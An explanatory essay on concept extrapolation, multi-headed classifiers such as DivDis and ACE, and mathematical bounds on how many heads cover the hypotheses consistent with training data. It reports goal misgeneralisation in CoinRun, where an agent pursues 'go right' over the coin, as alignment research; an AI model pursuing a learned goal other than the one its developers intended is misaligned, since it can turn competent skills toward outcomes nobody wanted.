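# Can a few diverse heads cover the many hypotheses that fit the same training data?

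## What is concept extrapolation, and what are the heads for?

Concept extrapolation is the task of taking a concept or goal that a machine-learning system learned in a narrow setting and extending it correctly to situations its training examples did not cover. This is difficult because the examples usually fit more than one concept. One family of methods trains a system to hold several interpretations of its examples at once, and a person then identifies the one the designers meant.

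*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a set of images and a challenge released in 2022 by the Oxford company Aligned AI, gives a small example. A developer trains an image classifier on photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and is labelled "happy", and every unsmiling face has SAD written across it and is labelled "sad". The developer then shows the classifier an unsmiling face with HAPPY written across it. An ordinary neural network might well answer "happy", because the lettering is more prominent than the expression. If the developer wanted a detector of human emotions, the network has learned the wrong thing. But the developer may have wanted a program that reads captions, in which case "happy" is correct, and nothing in the training photographs rules this out.

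Aligned AI proposes having the algorithm produce both classifiers, one for expressions and one for text, and then showing a human an image to which the two give different labels. The human's answer labels that image and also determines which classifier to use on all the others. This makes better use of the human's time than having them label each unfamiliar image that a system flags.

The benchmark tests only the first half of the proposal. Competitors receive the labelled photographs and an unlabelled set containing all four combinations of face and caption, and they must return a classifier for each feature. The share of images on which face and caption conflict is the *mix rate*. A low mix rate makes the task harder, because fewer images show that the two features are separate. Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 for its own method at a mix rate of 10 per cent, where 1 is perfect. Even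 two classifiers that both classified images by caption would average 0.75, because they would get every caption and half of the expressions right.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, introduced the term *model splintering* in 2020 for the general problem behind the captioned faces. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, explains the problem with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart. This definition was clear and easy to apply, and a stopped heart reliably came with the other marks of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Once medicine advanced, a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.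 The usual definition has since changed to brain death, and a technology for rebuilding brains would force it to change again.

On this account, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, and the concept splinters when those features stop being correlated. A new technology, a new environment, or the AI system's own actions can cause this. Franklin and colleagues define concept extrapolation as extending a splintered concept to the new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value or a goal, they call this value extrapolation.

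That definition gives an aim but doesn't explain how to tell which extension preserves the meaning. With death, people had to decide. If the machine generates candidate meanings and then asks people to choose, they decide here too, while the machine detects that a decision is needed and presents the options.

### Why the proposal concerns the goals of AI systems

The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It is mainly meant to address the problem of an agent that has learned the wrong goal, which could do more harm than a misread caption.

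Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In every training level they put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agent still jumped the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had picked up the one that was apparently easier to learn.

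This is called *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for a different goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that it may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. So where designers can foresee an ambiguity and produce examples that resolve it, ordinary training can solve much of the problem. Concept extrapolation is meant for ambiguities they did not foresee, or for which they have no labelled examples.

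*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on this game. The algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learned from the ordinary levels which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording the images from the first 50 time-steps of play without receiving any reward information. By comparing the new images with the old ones, it produced two candidate reward functions, one that matched going right and one that matched getting the coin. A human could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each, which would supply one bit of information. The agent then trained for a further 100,000 time-steps on the random levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

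The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent, which maximises the average of both candidate rewards and asks nobody | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

An agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident, so the results are compared with a baseline. The standard agent gained 3.63 percentage points over that baseline, and the ACE agent gained 16.20. In one level, after passing the coin, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turned back and took the coin.

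Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the CoinRun challenge. That seems too strong, since the agent misses more than a quarter of the coins. They give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on the random levels, so it is hard to tell how many of the misses come from a poorly learned goal and how many from poor play. The experiment does show that an algorithm can recover a usable version of the intended goal from unlabelled experience when there are two possible goals and it produces two candidates.

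### The hypotheses that fit the data

Most of the research on the method concerns classifiers, where the terms are easier to define. The *source data* are the labelled training examples, such as the faces with matching captions. The *target data* are unlabelled examples from the new setting, such as the faces with every combination of caption and expression. A *training-consistent hypothesis* is any labelling rule that fits the source data perfectly or almost perfectly, whatever labels it gives elsewhere. The *intended concept* is the training-consistent hypothesis that the designers meant.

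*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines fitting precisely. F is a family of possible classifiers, and L(f) is the average penalty that a classifier f incurs for wrong predictions on examples of the same kind as the source data. For a small number ε, the *ε-optimal set* contains every f in F with L(f) ≤ ε. If the penalty is 1 for each mistake and ε is 0.01, the set contains every classifier in F that is wrong on at most 1% of such examples.

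Testing on held-out source data does not help to choose within this set, because all of its members do well on such a test by definition. Ordinary training returns only one member, and which one depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture, its pretraining and its optimiser to favour some of the hypotheses that fit. Neural networks tend to learn simple and prominent features. This explains the caption reader, as well as a medical example from Lee and colleagues. A classifier trained to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can end up detecting the thin drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, which would make it of little use for patients who have not yet been treated.

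In a *spurious correlation*, an unintended feature tends to occur with the label in the source data. Usually the correlation has exceptions, such as a few X-rays of untreated patients, and established methods give those exceptions extra weight. In a *complete spurious correlation*, the unintended feature predicts the label perfectly on all the source data, so there are no exceptions to weight. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define concept extrapolation as reproducing the intended concept on the target data using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They point out that under complete correlation, this data does not determine the intended concept. They therefore aim first for a set of classifiers with one member for each correlated concept, then use a small number of target labels to pick the right member.

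The classifiers in such a set are often *heads*. A multi-headed network has a shared body, which turns an image into internal features, and several heads, which each use those features to label the image. Each head stands for one hypothesis. Sharing the body saves computation because it processes each image only once, however many heads the network has.

### Two stages, with cows and camels

Lee and colleagues explain their procedure, DivDis, with an imaginary set of photographs. In the source data every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could label these images perfectly by recognising the animal, and another by recognising the ground. The target data are unlabelled and include cows in the desert and camels in meadows.

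The first stage is *diversification*. The developer trains a network with two heads, both of which must label the source photographs correctly, so each must label a cow on grass as a cow. Training also penalises the heads for giving matching answers on the unlabelled target photographs. This penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right. One way to satisfy both demands is for one head to rely on the animal and the other on the ground, since those two rules agree on every source photograph but disagree on target photographs such as a cow in the desert.

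Disagreement alone would be a poor training objective. Lee and colleagues point out that one head could reverse another's answers on all the target data, so the two would always disagree while relying on the same feature. They therefore train the heads to make predictions that are close to statistically independent, meaning that one head's answer on a target image is little help in predicting the other's. Other methods use different training objectives.

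The second stage, *disambiguation*, needs information from outside the two datasets. The procedure ranks the target photographs by how strongly the heads differ on them, has a person label the top-ranked ones, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the imaginary case, one photograph of a cow in the desert is enough. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at a map of which part of a source image each head relies on. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe a variant in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They trained a tank detector on photographs of tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm found a second hypothesis, and the two photographs on which the hypotheses differed most made it obvious which one was detecting tanks.

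Choosing between heads helps little if none of them has learned the right feature. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, which they altered so that in the source data waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two networks trained independently, with no pressure to differ, scored 34.8 per cent, and letting the second stage choose between them raised this only to 36.0 per cent. DivDis, also with two heads, reached 82.4 per cent. Both independent networks had presumably learned to rely mainly on the background, so there was no bird classifier for a human's answers to select.

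The approach therefore depends on *coverage*, which means having at least one head that comes close to the intended concept on the target data. Two heads could provide coverage in the cases above because the researchers had built, or imagined, datasets with two conspicuous features. Daniels and colleagues make a similar assumption in their formal account, where the number of classifiers equals the number of correlated concepts, which is two in their main experiments. A developer with real data does not know how many correlated concepts there are. Some heads may also be wasted, since Daniels and colleagues warn that hypotheses may come to disagree over unrelated features while still performing well on the source data.

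Even in CoinRun, a third hypothesis fits the training levels. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the same system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Two heads cannot represent "go right", "reach the wall" and "get the coin" separately. The number of heads a developer needs depends on how many hypotheses fit, and that number can be exponentially large for inputs as rich as images.

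## How many hypotheses fit the same training data?

The answer depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Suppose k binary features describe each training example, and either all k are present and the label is "yes", or all k are absent and the label is "no". In the captioned faces example, k = 2 and the features are a smile and the word HAPPY. However many photographs the developer collects, they show only these two patterns, so any rule that labels both correctly is training-consistent.

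A developer who expects the intended concept to be a single feature has k rules to consider, but the concept might require several features together. A *conjunction* is a rule that outputs "yes" exactly when every feature on some list is present. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^k lists. The empty list doesn't fit the training data, because it would give "yes" to the all-absent pattern. The other 2^k − 1 lists all fit.

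The count is largest when we include every rule that depends on the features, even those that nobody could state briefly. Such a rule is a *Boolean function*, which assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the 2^k possible feature patterns. The training data determine the answer for two patterns and leave 2^k − 2 free. Each free pattern doubles the number of possible functions, so 2^(2^k − 2) functions fit the data.

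| Features (k) | Single-feature rules | Conjunctions | Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | about 10^9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | about 4.5 × 10^307 |

For the faces, the four functions differ only in how they treat the two kinds of conflicting image:

| Rule for "happy" | Smiling face, caption SAD | Unsmiling face, caption HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | yes | no |
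| Caption | no | yes |
| Both | no | no |
| Either | yes | yes |

Aligned AI's benchmark requires the first two. The other two are also plausible. For example, a developer who wanted to avoid false alarms could well mean "both". With three features, the 64 functions that fit the training data perfectly include a sensible majority vote ("yes" if at least two features are present) and a rule that answers "yes" whenever the number of features present is odd.

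### Superexponential concept space

The last column grows so fast because it is an exponential of an exponential. *Superexponential Conceptspace*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the general formula. With n yes-or-no properties, there are 2^n possible descriptions of an object, and 2^(2^n) possible concepts, because a concept can include or exclude each description. Training data in which all the features agree fix only two answers, which removes only three quarters of the functions whether k is 2 or 10. Further examples of the same two patterns remove nothing more.

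*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, counts the concepts a learner could consider in a textbook example about which days are good for tennis. A day has one of three kinds of sky and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, so there are 24 possible days. A simple learner might consider only concepts that require a particular value for some attributes and ignore the rest, which gives 109 concepts, including "never". If any set of days can be a concept, there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, concepts.

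The learner then sees three labelled days. Two are sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak wind, and both are good for tennis. The third is rainy, cold, humid and windy, and is bad. Only six of the 109 simple concepts fit all three labels. In the full space, either label is possible for each of the other 21 days, so 2^21 (2,097,152) concepts fit. For any day the learner has not seen, exactly half of these concepts give "yes" and half give "no". Unless the learner prefers some of these concepts to others, the training data provide no guidance about new days.

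More attributes widen the gap. With forty binary attributes, there are over a trillion possible examples. A learner restricted to the simple concepts might need only 64 of them, if each example ruled out half the remaining concepts. A learner open to every concept would have to see them all. The essay concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias". So 2^(2^k − 2) is the number of hypotheses open to a learner with no preferences, and every working system has some.

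### What counts as a feature

These formulas require a value for k, but with images it is not obvious what k is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses this using "double MNIST", which is built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image has two matching digits, one above the other. A zero over a zero is labelled "zero", and a one over a one is labelled "one". People immediately see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero is also enough to separate the classes, and so is its upper right curve. Armstrong counts every piece of every digit as a feature, which makes hundreds. If there were just 100, about 1.3 × 10^30 conjunctions would fit.

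Armstrong thinks the number of useful features depends on the unlabelled data. If the new images include many zeros over ones and ones over zeros, the two whole digits are the features that no longer match. The strokes within each digit still go together, so a rule based on one stroke of the top digit gives the same answers as a rule based on any other. If the new images instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the strokes no longer go together and the relevant features are different. This example has only two hypotheses partly because people judged which features matter and partly because of the images the developer happened to collect.

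### Counting labels instead of features

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a study of methods such as DivDis, counts the possible labellings of the target data, which avoids having to decide what a feature is. If a model can represent every labelling, as large neural networks roughly can, fitting the source data constrains only its answers on that data. With q classes and n target examples, it could still label the target data in q^n ways. Office-Home, one of the datasets in the study, has photographs of 65 kinds of object, so ten unlabelled photographs from it allow 65^10 labellings, or about 1.3 × 10^18.

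Lee and colleagues use the target data to shrink the set of hypotheses. They treat two training-consistent rules f and g as equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every target example x, and they count all equivalent rules as one. This is a large reduction in one sense, because infinitely many settings of a network's continuous weights can fit the source data. A developer has no simple way to compare two such functions on every possible input, but can easily compare two finite lists of predictions.

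The number of equivalence classes can be finite but still enormous. With two possible labels, there are 2^n possible lists of predictions on n target examples. If the model can produce any of these lists while fitting the source data, there are 2^n classes. Otherwise there are fewer, depending on which target examples the rules can tell apart. For example, take 1,000 target photographs of faces that cover all four combinations of caption and expression. Rules that respond only to those two features fall into four classes, however many photographs there are. A network that can treat each photograph individually, using its lighting, background or a few stray pixels, has up to 2^1000 classes, or about 10^301.

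The equivalence also holds only for the target data at hand. In the double-MNIST case with whole digits, a rule based on the left curve of the top digit and a rule based on the right curve are in the same class, but they would give different answers if later images showed the curves separately. A developer who chose that class would still not know which rule the system had learned.

### Counts from real data

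For some simple kinds of model, researchers have listed every good hypothesis on real data. A *Rashomon set* contains all the models in a family that score almost as well as the best one. The name comes from "Rashomon effect", a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for the fact that many different models can explain the same data well. The best-studied family is *decision trees*, which classify an example by applying a series of tests to its features.

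Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, made the first complete list of this sort for trees. They score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf (an endpoint where the tree gives an answer). The list contains every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, avoids checking every possible tree by proving that large groups of them cannot score well enough. The table gives its results with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a tolerance of 10 per cent (15 per cent for the voting records). The larger counts are approximate because they are the running time multiplied by the number of trees found per second.

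| Dataset | Examples | Binary features | Near-optimal trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Voting Records | 435 | 32 | 1 |
| FICO (loan defaults) | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 |
| COMPAS (arrests after release from prison) | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 |
| Monk2 (a small standard test set) | 169 | 11 | 106 million |
| Expensive Restaurant (use of coupons) | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million |

The voting records have the most features but only one near-optimal tree, so the number of features alone is a poor guide to how many trees fit. The count also depends heavily on the settings. When Xin and colleagues halved the leaf penalty on COMPAS and raised the tolerance to 15 per cent, the set grew from about 265,000 trees to a trillion. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, put the possible size at more than a trillion for ten features and trees four questions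 deep. They consider sets of more than a million impractical to analyse.

Some of these trees express the same rule in different forms. A tree that asks about feature A and then feature B can give the same answers as one that asks about B first. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, converted each tree into a standard logical formula and counted the distinct formulas. They limited the trees to three questions deep and averaged the counts over five subsets of each dataset. On COMPAS, 12,785 near-optimal trees represented 2,135 different rules, and on a dataset about accepting coupons, 666 trees represented 55. Across their four main datasets, 80 to 92 per cent of the trees were duplicates. That still left 4,657 rules for a breast cancer dataset with only 569 tumours. These figures may need some correction. *Efficient & Correct Predictive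 Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that the conversion method can misjudge whether two trees are equivalent unless two conditions hold, one of which may be hard to guarantee.

Other choices make the counts too low. The earlier algorithms need yes-or-no features, so researchers turn a measurement such as age into a few questions such as "under 26?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists trees that can split a measurement at any point, and finds that coarse questions can miss many good trees. They can also miss important features and people for whom good trees make different predictions.

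Rashomon sets are also tiny compared with the hypothesis families they come from. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite earlier work in which even large Rashomon sets made up about 10^-37 per cent of all the hypotheses. Fitting the data therefore rules out nearly all hypotheses, but there can still be far too many left to inspect.

The size of a Rashomon set is only a rough guide to the number of hypotheses consistent with the training data. On noisy data such as COMPAS, even the best tree makes mistakes, and two trees with equal scores may make them on different people. Some of the variety is therefore disagreement about the training examples. With the captioned faces, by contrast, the hypotheses agree on all the training data and disagree only on new images. Still, the Rashomon results show that large numbers of good hypotheses occur in ordinary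 datasets with a dozen or so features, even when nobody has arranged for the features to agree.

Nobody has a comparable list for image networks. According to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), exact enumeration exists only for fairly simple model families, such as decision trees and rule lists. For more complex models, researchers train repeatedly on resampled data, which typically finds only some of the models that fit.

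### How many would training ever reach?

A hypothesis can fit the data without any realistic training run producing it. The tree experiments can show how many good trees training misses, because the full list of near-optimal trees is known. Xin and colleagues gave four standard methods about as much computing time as TreeFARMS had used. On Monk2, the most successful method drew random samples of the data and found the best tree for each, which yielded about 14 trees out of 106 million near-optimal ones. On COMPAS, a random forest, which grows many trees on varied samples, did best and found about 200 of 265,000. More time would have turned up more trees, but the methods kept producing duplicates, and most of the distinct trees they found scored too poorly to count as near-optimal. Arslan and colleagues saw the same pattern with trees that predict numbers. Training repeatedly on random samples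 for a minute found orders of magnitude fewer good trees than their own enumeration did.

Neural networks probably reach an even smaller share of the hypotheses that fit, though no one can measure that share without listing them all. Most of the 2^1000 possible labellings of the face photographs follow no pattern, and a network trained in the usual way is very unlikely to learn any particular one of them. Benoit and colleagues found that the hypotheses produced by two diversification methods match the learning algorithm's inductive bias, even though the methods push the hypotheses to differ. Inductive bias therefore narrows the search for heads trained to disagree, as it does for a single network.

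A few heads might be enough to cover the small number of hypotheses that training tends to reach, but this helps only if the intended concept is among them, and a developer cannot assume that it is. In the Waterbirds experiment, two independently trained networks apparently both missed the bird classifier that DivDis found. A guarantee that makes no assumption about inductive bias has to allow for every labelling that fits the training data, so the number of heads it requires depends on that much larger number of hypotheses.

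## How many heads would guarantee coverage?

Lee and colleagues want their heads to cover the hypotheses that fit the source data "as comprehensively as possible". That goal doesn't specify how many heads are needed. With two possible labels, each hypothesis is again a string of n ones and zeros, which are its answers on the n target examples. The distance between two hypotheses is the share of examples on which their strings differ, so a head at distance 0.1 from the intended concept labels 90 per cent of the target data correctly.

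A string is *admissible* if the developer cannot rule it out as the intended one. A set of heads covers the admissible strings at tolerance r if every admissible string is within distance r of at least one head. The *covering number* is the smallest number of heads that can do this.

Coverage means little unless the tolerance is well below the mix rate. If captions and expressions conflict in only 10 per cent of the target photographs, a caption reader agrees with an expression detector on the other 90 per cent. At r = 0.1, the caption reader would count as covering the expression detector despite getting every conflicting photograph wrong.

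### When every labelling is admissible

Suppose a model can fit the source data and still label the target data in any way at all, so that all 2^n strings are admissible. A head covers only the strings that differ from its own in at most rn places. For r below one half, there are at most 2^(nH(r)) of these, where H is the *binary entropy*:

H(r) = r log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − r))

This function rises from 0 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.5. K heads cover at most K × 2^(nH(r)) strings between them, so covering all 2^n strings requires

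K ≥ 2^(n(1 − H(r))).

*A packing lemma for VCN_k-dimension and learning high-dimensional data* (Coregliano and Malliaris, 2025) proves this bound with the same counting argument. For 100 target examples and a tolerance of 10 per cent, H(0.1) is about 0.469, so the bound is 2^53.1, or about 10^16 heads. The table gives the minimum for other tolerances and for a larger target set.

| Tolerated error | 100 target examples | 1,000 target examples |
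|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^16 | 7 × 10^159 |
| 20% | 2 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^83 |
| 30% | 3,700 | 5 × 10^35 |
| 40% | 8 | 6 × 10^8 |

Collecting more target data makes the guarantee more expensive, because each new example doubles the number of admissible strings.

No choice of heads could improve these figures, and a random choice would not do much worse. If the developer picks K strings at random, the expected number of uncovered strings falls below one once K exceeds n ln 2 times the simple counting minimum, or about 69 times the minimum for 100 examples. Fifty heads with a tolerance of 10 per cent would cover fewer than one in 10^15 of the possible labellings of 100 examples.

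### Diverse heads that are all useless

A moderate number of very different heads does not guarantee that any of them will do better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that, for any intended labelling of n target points, there is a set of 2n − 1 heads in which any two agree on at most half the points and none is more than 50 per cent accurate. Two heads that always give opposite answers already guarantee 50 per cent, since one of them must be right on at least half the points.

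The proof uses a *Hadamard matrix*, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half the columns. The simplest way to build one is by doubling, starting from a single +1. Each round arranges four copies of the current table in a square and reverses every sign in the bottom-right copy. Two rounds give a table with four rows, which are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001 if we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. Including the opposite of each row gives 2n = 8 strings. Any two of them agree on two of the four points, except that a row and its opposite agree on none.

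Let 1111 be the intended labelling. For example, all four target photographs might show cows, with 1 standing for "cow". The other seven strings are the heads.

| Head | Correct labels out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 2 |
| 1100 | 2 |
| 1001 | 2 |
| 0101 | 2 |
| 0011 | 2 |
| 0110 | 2 |
| 0000 | 0 |

These heads are as diverse as the proposition requires, but a person who labelled all four photographs would find no good head to select. They could still recover the intended labelling by reversing all the answers of the head 0000. Removing that head leaves 2n − 2 heads, each exactly half right even when reversed.

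The same construction works for any other intended labelling. For example, flipping the third digit of all eight strings turns 1111 into 1101. No distance changes, because flipping the same digit in two strings preserves whether they match there. The seven heads become 1000, 1110, 1011, 0111, 0001, 0100 and 0010, and again none gets more than two points right.

This proof needs a Hadamard matrix with n rows, which can exist only when n is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. If the signs are arranged so that the first row is all +1s, the second row must have equal numbers of +1s and −1s. Any third row must split each of those halves equally, which requires n to be a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that one is now known for every multiple of 4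 below 2,396. Until August 2026, the smallest multiple of 4 without a known matrix was 668. The doubling method also provides a matrix for every power of two, however large.

Benoit and colleagues state the proposition for every n, but it fails for n = 3. There it would require six strings, including the intended one, any two of which differ in at least two places. The eight strings of length three form four pairs whose members differ only in the last digit. The set can include at most one string from each pair, so it can have at most four members.

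The exception matters little in practice. With 1,003 target points, for example, applying the construction to 1,000 of them and labelling the other three arbitrarily gives 1,999 heads that agree with each other, and with the intended labelling, on at most 503 points.

A similar result holds for more than two classes. Benoit and colleagues show that if the number of classes q is prime and the number of points n is a power of q, there can be qn − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most 1/q of the points and none is right on more than 1/q of them. With three classes and nine points, for example, there can be 26 heads, each right on at most three of the nine points. The result does not apply to Office-Home, which has 65 classes, because 65 is not prime.

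Hadamard rows also defeat the DivDis objective, which measures diversity differently from the proposition. DivDis penalises statistical dependence, and opposite heads such as 1010 and 0101 are completely dependent, so the opposites have to be left out. Suppose the intended labelling gives "yes" to exactly half the points, as 1100 does. Removing the constant row 1111 and the intended row as well leaves 1010 and 1001. Each gives "yes" to half the points and is statistically independent of the other and of the intended labelling. With 1,000 points there would be 998 such heads, with no penalty for dependence, and each would be 50 per cent accurate.

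Using all 2n strings as heads would guarantee that at least one is right on slightly more than half of the points. We can score each row by taking the number of points where it agrees with the intended labelling and subtracting the number where it disagrees. Because the rows are perpendicular, the squares of the n scores add up to n², so at least one score is √n or more in absolute value. Either that row or its opposite is then right on at least 1/2 + 1/(2√n) of the points. For 1,024 points this is 51.6 per cent, and if the matrix is built by doubling, there are labellings on which no head does better.

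If the heads can be slightly less diverse, far more than 2n of them can be useless. *VC bounds on the cardinality of nearly orthogonal function classes* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Mossel, 2010) uses random strings to construct exponentially large sets of labellings in which every pair agrees on close to half the points. By its formula, there can be about 22,000 labellings of 1,000 points in which every pair agrees on between 40 and 60 per cent of the points. If the designers meant one of these labellings, all the others could be heads, and none would be more than 60 per cent accurate.

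These results all show that useless sets of diverse heads exist, but not that training would find one. Benoit and colleagues point out that two hypotheses have often been enough in experiments, although the target sets contained many more than two examples. They infer that the successful heads must be biased towards the intended concept as well as diverse. That seems right, and it means any guarantee has to come from assumptions about which hypotheses are possible or likely.

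### Restricting the hypotheses

If the developer knows that the intended concept is one of k single features, k heads are enough, one for each feature, and the tolerance can be zero. But many families of rules have infinitely many members. For example, a blood test might indicate illness above some cut-off, and the cut-off could be any number.

The standard measure of how rich such a family is, its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* or VC dimension, is the largest number d such that the family can label some set of d points in all 2^d ways. For any single reading, some cut-off rule labels it "ill" and another labels it "healthy", but for two different readings, none labels the lower one "ill" and the higher one "healthy", so d = 1. For the training-consistent rules on k yes-or-no features, d is at most log₂ k for single features, k − 1 for conjunctions and 2^k − 2 for all Boolean functions.

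A small VC dimension rules out most strings. By Sauer's lemma, a family with VC dimension d can produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) different strings on n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. With d = 3 and 100 points, the limit is 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible strings.

That count still grows with n, but the mathematician David Haussler found a bound that does not. In the form that Gottlieb and colleagues give, the number of hypotheses in the family that can all be at least r apart is at most

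e(d + 1)(2e/r)^d,

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. To turn this into a bound on heads, keep adding hypotheses from the family as heads, each at least r from all the others, until no more will fit. Every remaining hypothesis must then be within r of some head, since otherwise it could have been added too. All the heads come from the family, so if the family contains only training-consistent hypotheses, they all fit the source data.

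Haussler's own proof is elaborate, but *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) sketches a short proof of a weaker bound that also does not depend on n. Take N hypotheses, any two of which differ on more than a share r of the target data, and draw m target examples at random. A given pair agrees on the whole sample with probability at most (1 − r)^m, which is at most 1/N² if m is at least 2 ln(N)/r. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so some sample separates every pair, and the N hypotheses produce N different strings on it. Sauer's lemma allows at most (em/d)^d strings when m is at least d. Since m only has to grow with the logarithm of N, this bounds N.

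Haussler's upper bound on the number of heads needed rises quickly with d, as the table shows for a tolerance of 10 per cent. The last column gives a minimum for the least favourable target data, from the entropy bound with d in place of n. That bound applies because the target data could consist of equal numbers of copies of d points that the family can label in every way, which reduces the problem to the unrestricted case with d points.

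| VC dimension | Heads that are always sufficient | Heads needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 296 | 2 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^9 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 × 10^18 | 40 |
| 20 | 3 × 10^36 | 1,574 |

The gap between the columns is wide, and for simple families the number of heads needed is near the low end. For example, five cut-off rules cover all the others at a tolerance of 10 per cent. If the developer places them at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the target readings, any other cut-off disagrees with the nearest head on at most a tenth of the readings.

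Lee and colleagues and Benoit and colleagues both use a two-dimensional task that is almost as easy. The points lie in a square, the source data fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters, and the classifiers are straight lines. In Benoit and colleagues' version, all the lines pass through the centre, and those that fit the source data can rotate only within the other two quarters. If the target data are spread evenly over the square, the two most extreme lines disagree on half the points, and three well-placed heads cover every line in that range at a tolerance of 10 per cent. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on their version and found that the heads together spanned the range of consistent lines. This is weaker evidence about images, because essentially one number, the angle of the line, describes every hypothesis in the task.

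With richer families, the number of heads must grow exponentially in d. Gottlieb and colleagues show this with a Hadamard matrix built by doubling. Its 2^d rows form a family with VC dimension d, and any two rows differ on half the points. At any tolerance below 25 per cent, one head can cover at most one row, so this family needs 2^d heads, which is more than a million when d = 20.

Coregliano and Malliaris also give the exact condition for such a guarantee. When the number of labels is finite, a fixed number of heads can cover a family on every possible target distribution only if the family's VC dimension is finite (or, with more than two labels, its Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension). These are the same families that can be learned from a limited number of labelled examples, so this coverage is available only where enough labelled target data would also solve the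 problem, although choosing among heads may take fewer labels.

The condition helps little for large neural networks. A network that can fit any labelling of n target examples has a VC dimension of at least n, and Haussler's bound is then larger than 2^n, the total number of labellings. A useful bound would have to be based on the much smaller set of functions that training tends to produce.

### Ranking the hypotheses by probability

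A developer who can't rule hypotheses out may still think some are more likely than others. Suppose each hypothesis has a prior probability of being the intended concept, before anyone asks a human. These probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/p hypotheses can have a probability of p or more. If the developer trains one head per hypothesis, from most to least probable, a concept with probability p is among the first 1/p heads.

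The same bound applies to a common prior that gives a hypothesis a probability of 2^−b if its shortest description in some fixed code takes b bits. Covering such a hypothesis may take up to 2^b heads, about a thousand for 10 bits and a billion for 30. All 2^b heads are needed when 2^b hypotheses have the same probability and none is close enough to another to share a head.

This exponential growth arises easily with ordinary concepts. With 100 features and a prior that favours rules with fewer features, covering every single-feature rule takes 100 heads. Adding every conjunction of two features brings the total to 5,050, and adding those of three brings it to 166,750. A tolerance above zero can reduce these numbers if many of the rules give similar labels on the target data.

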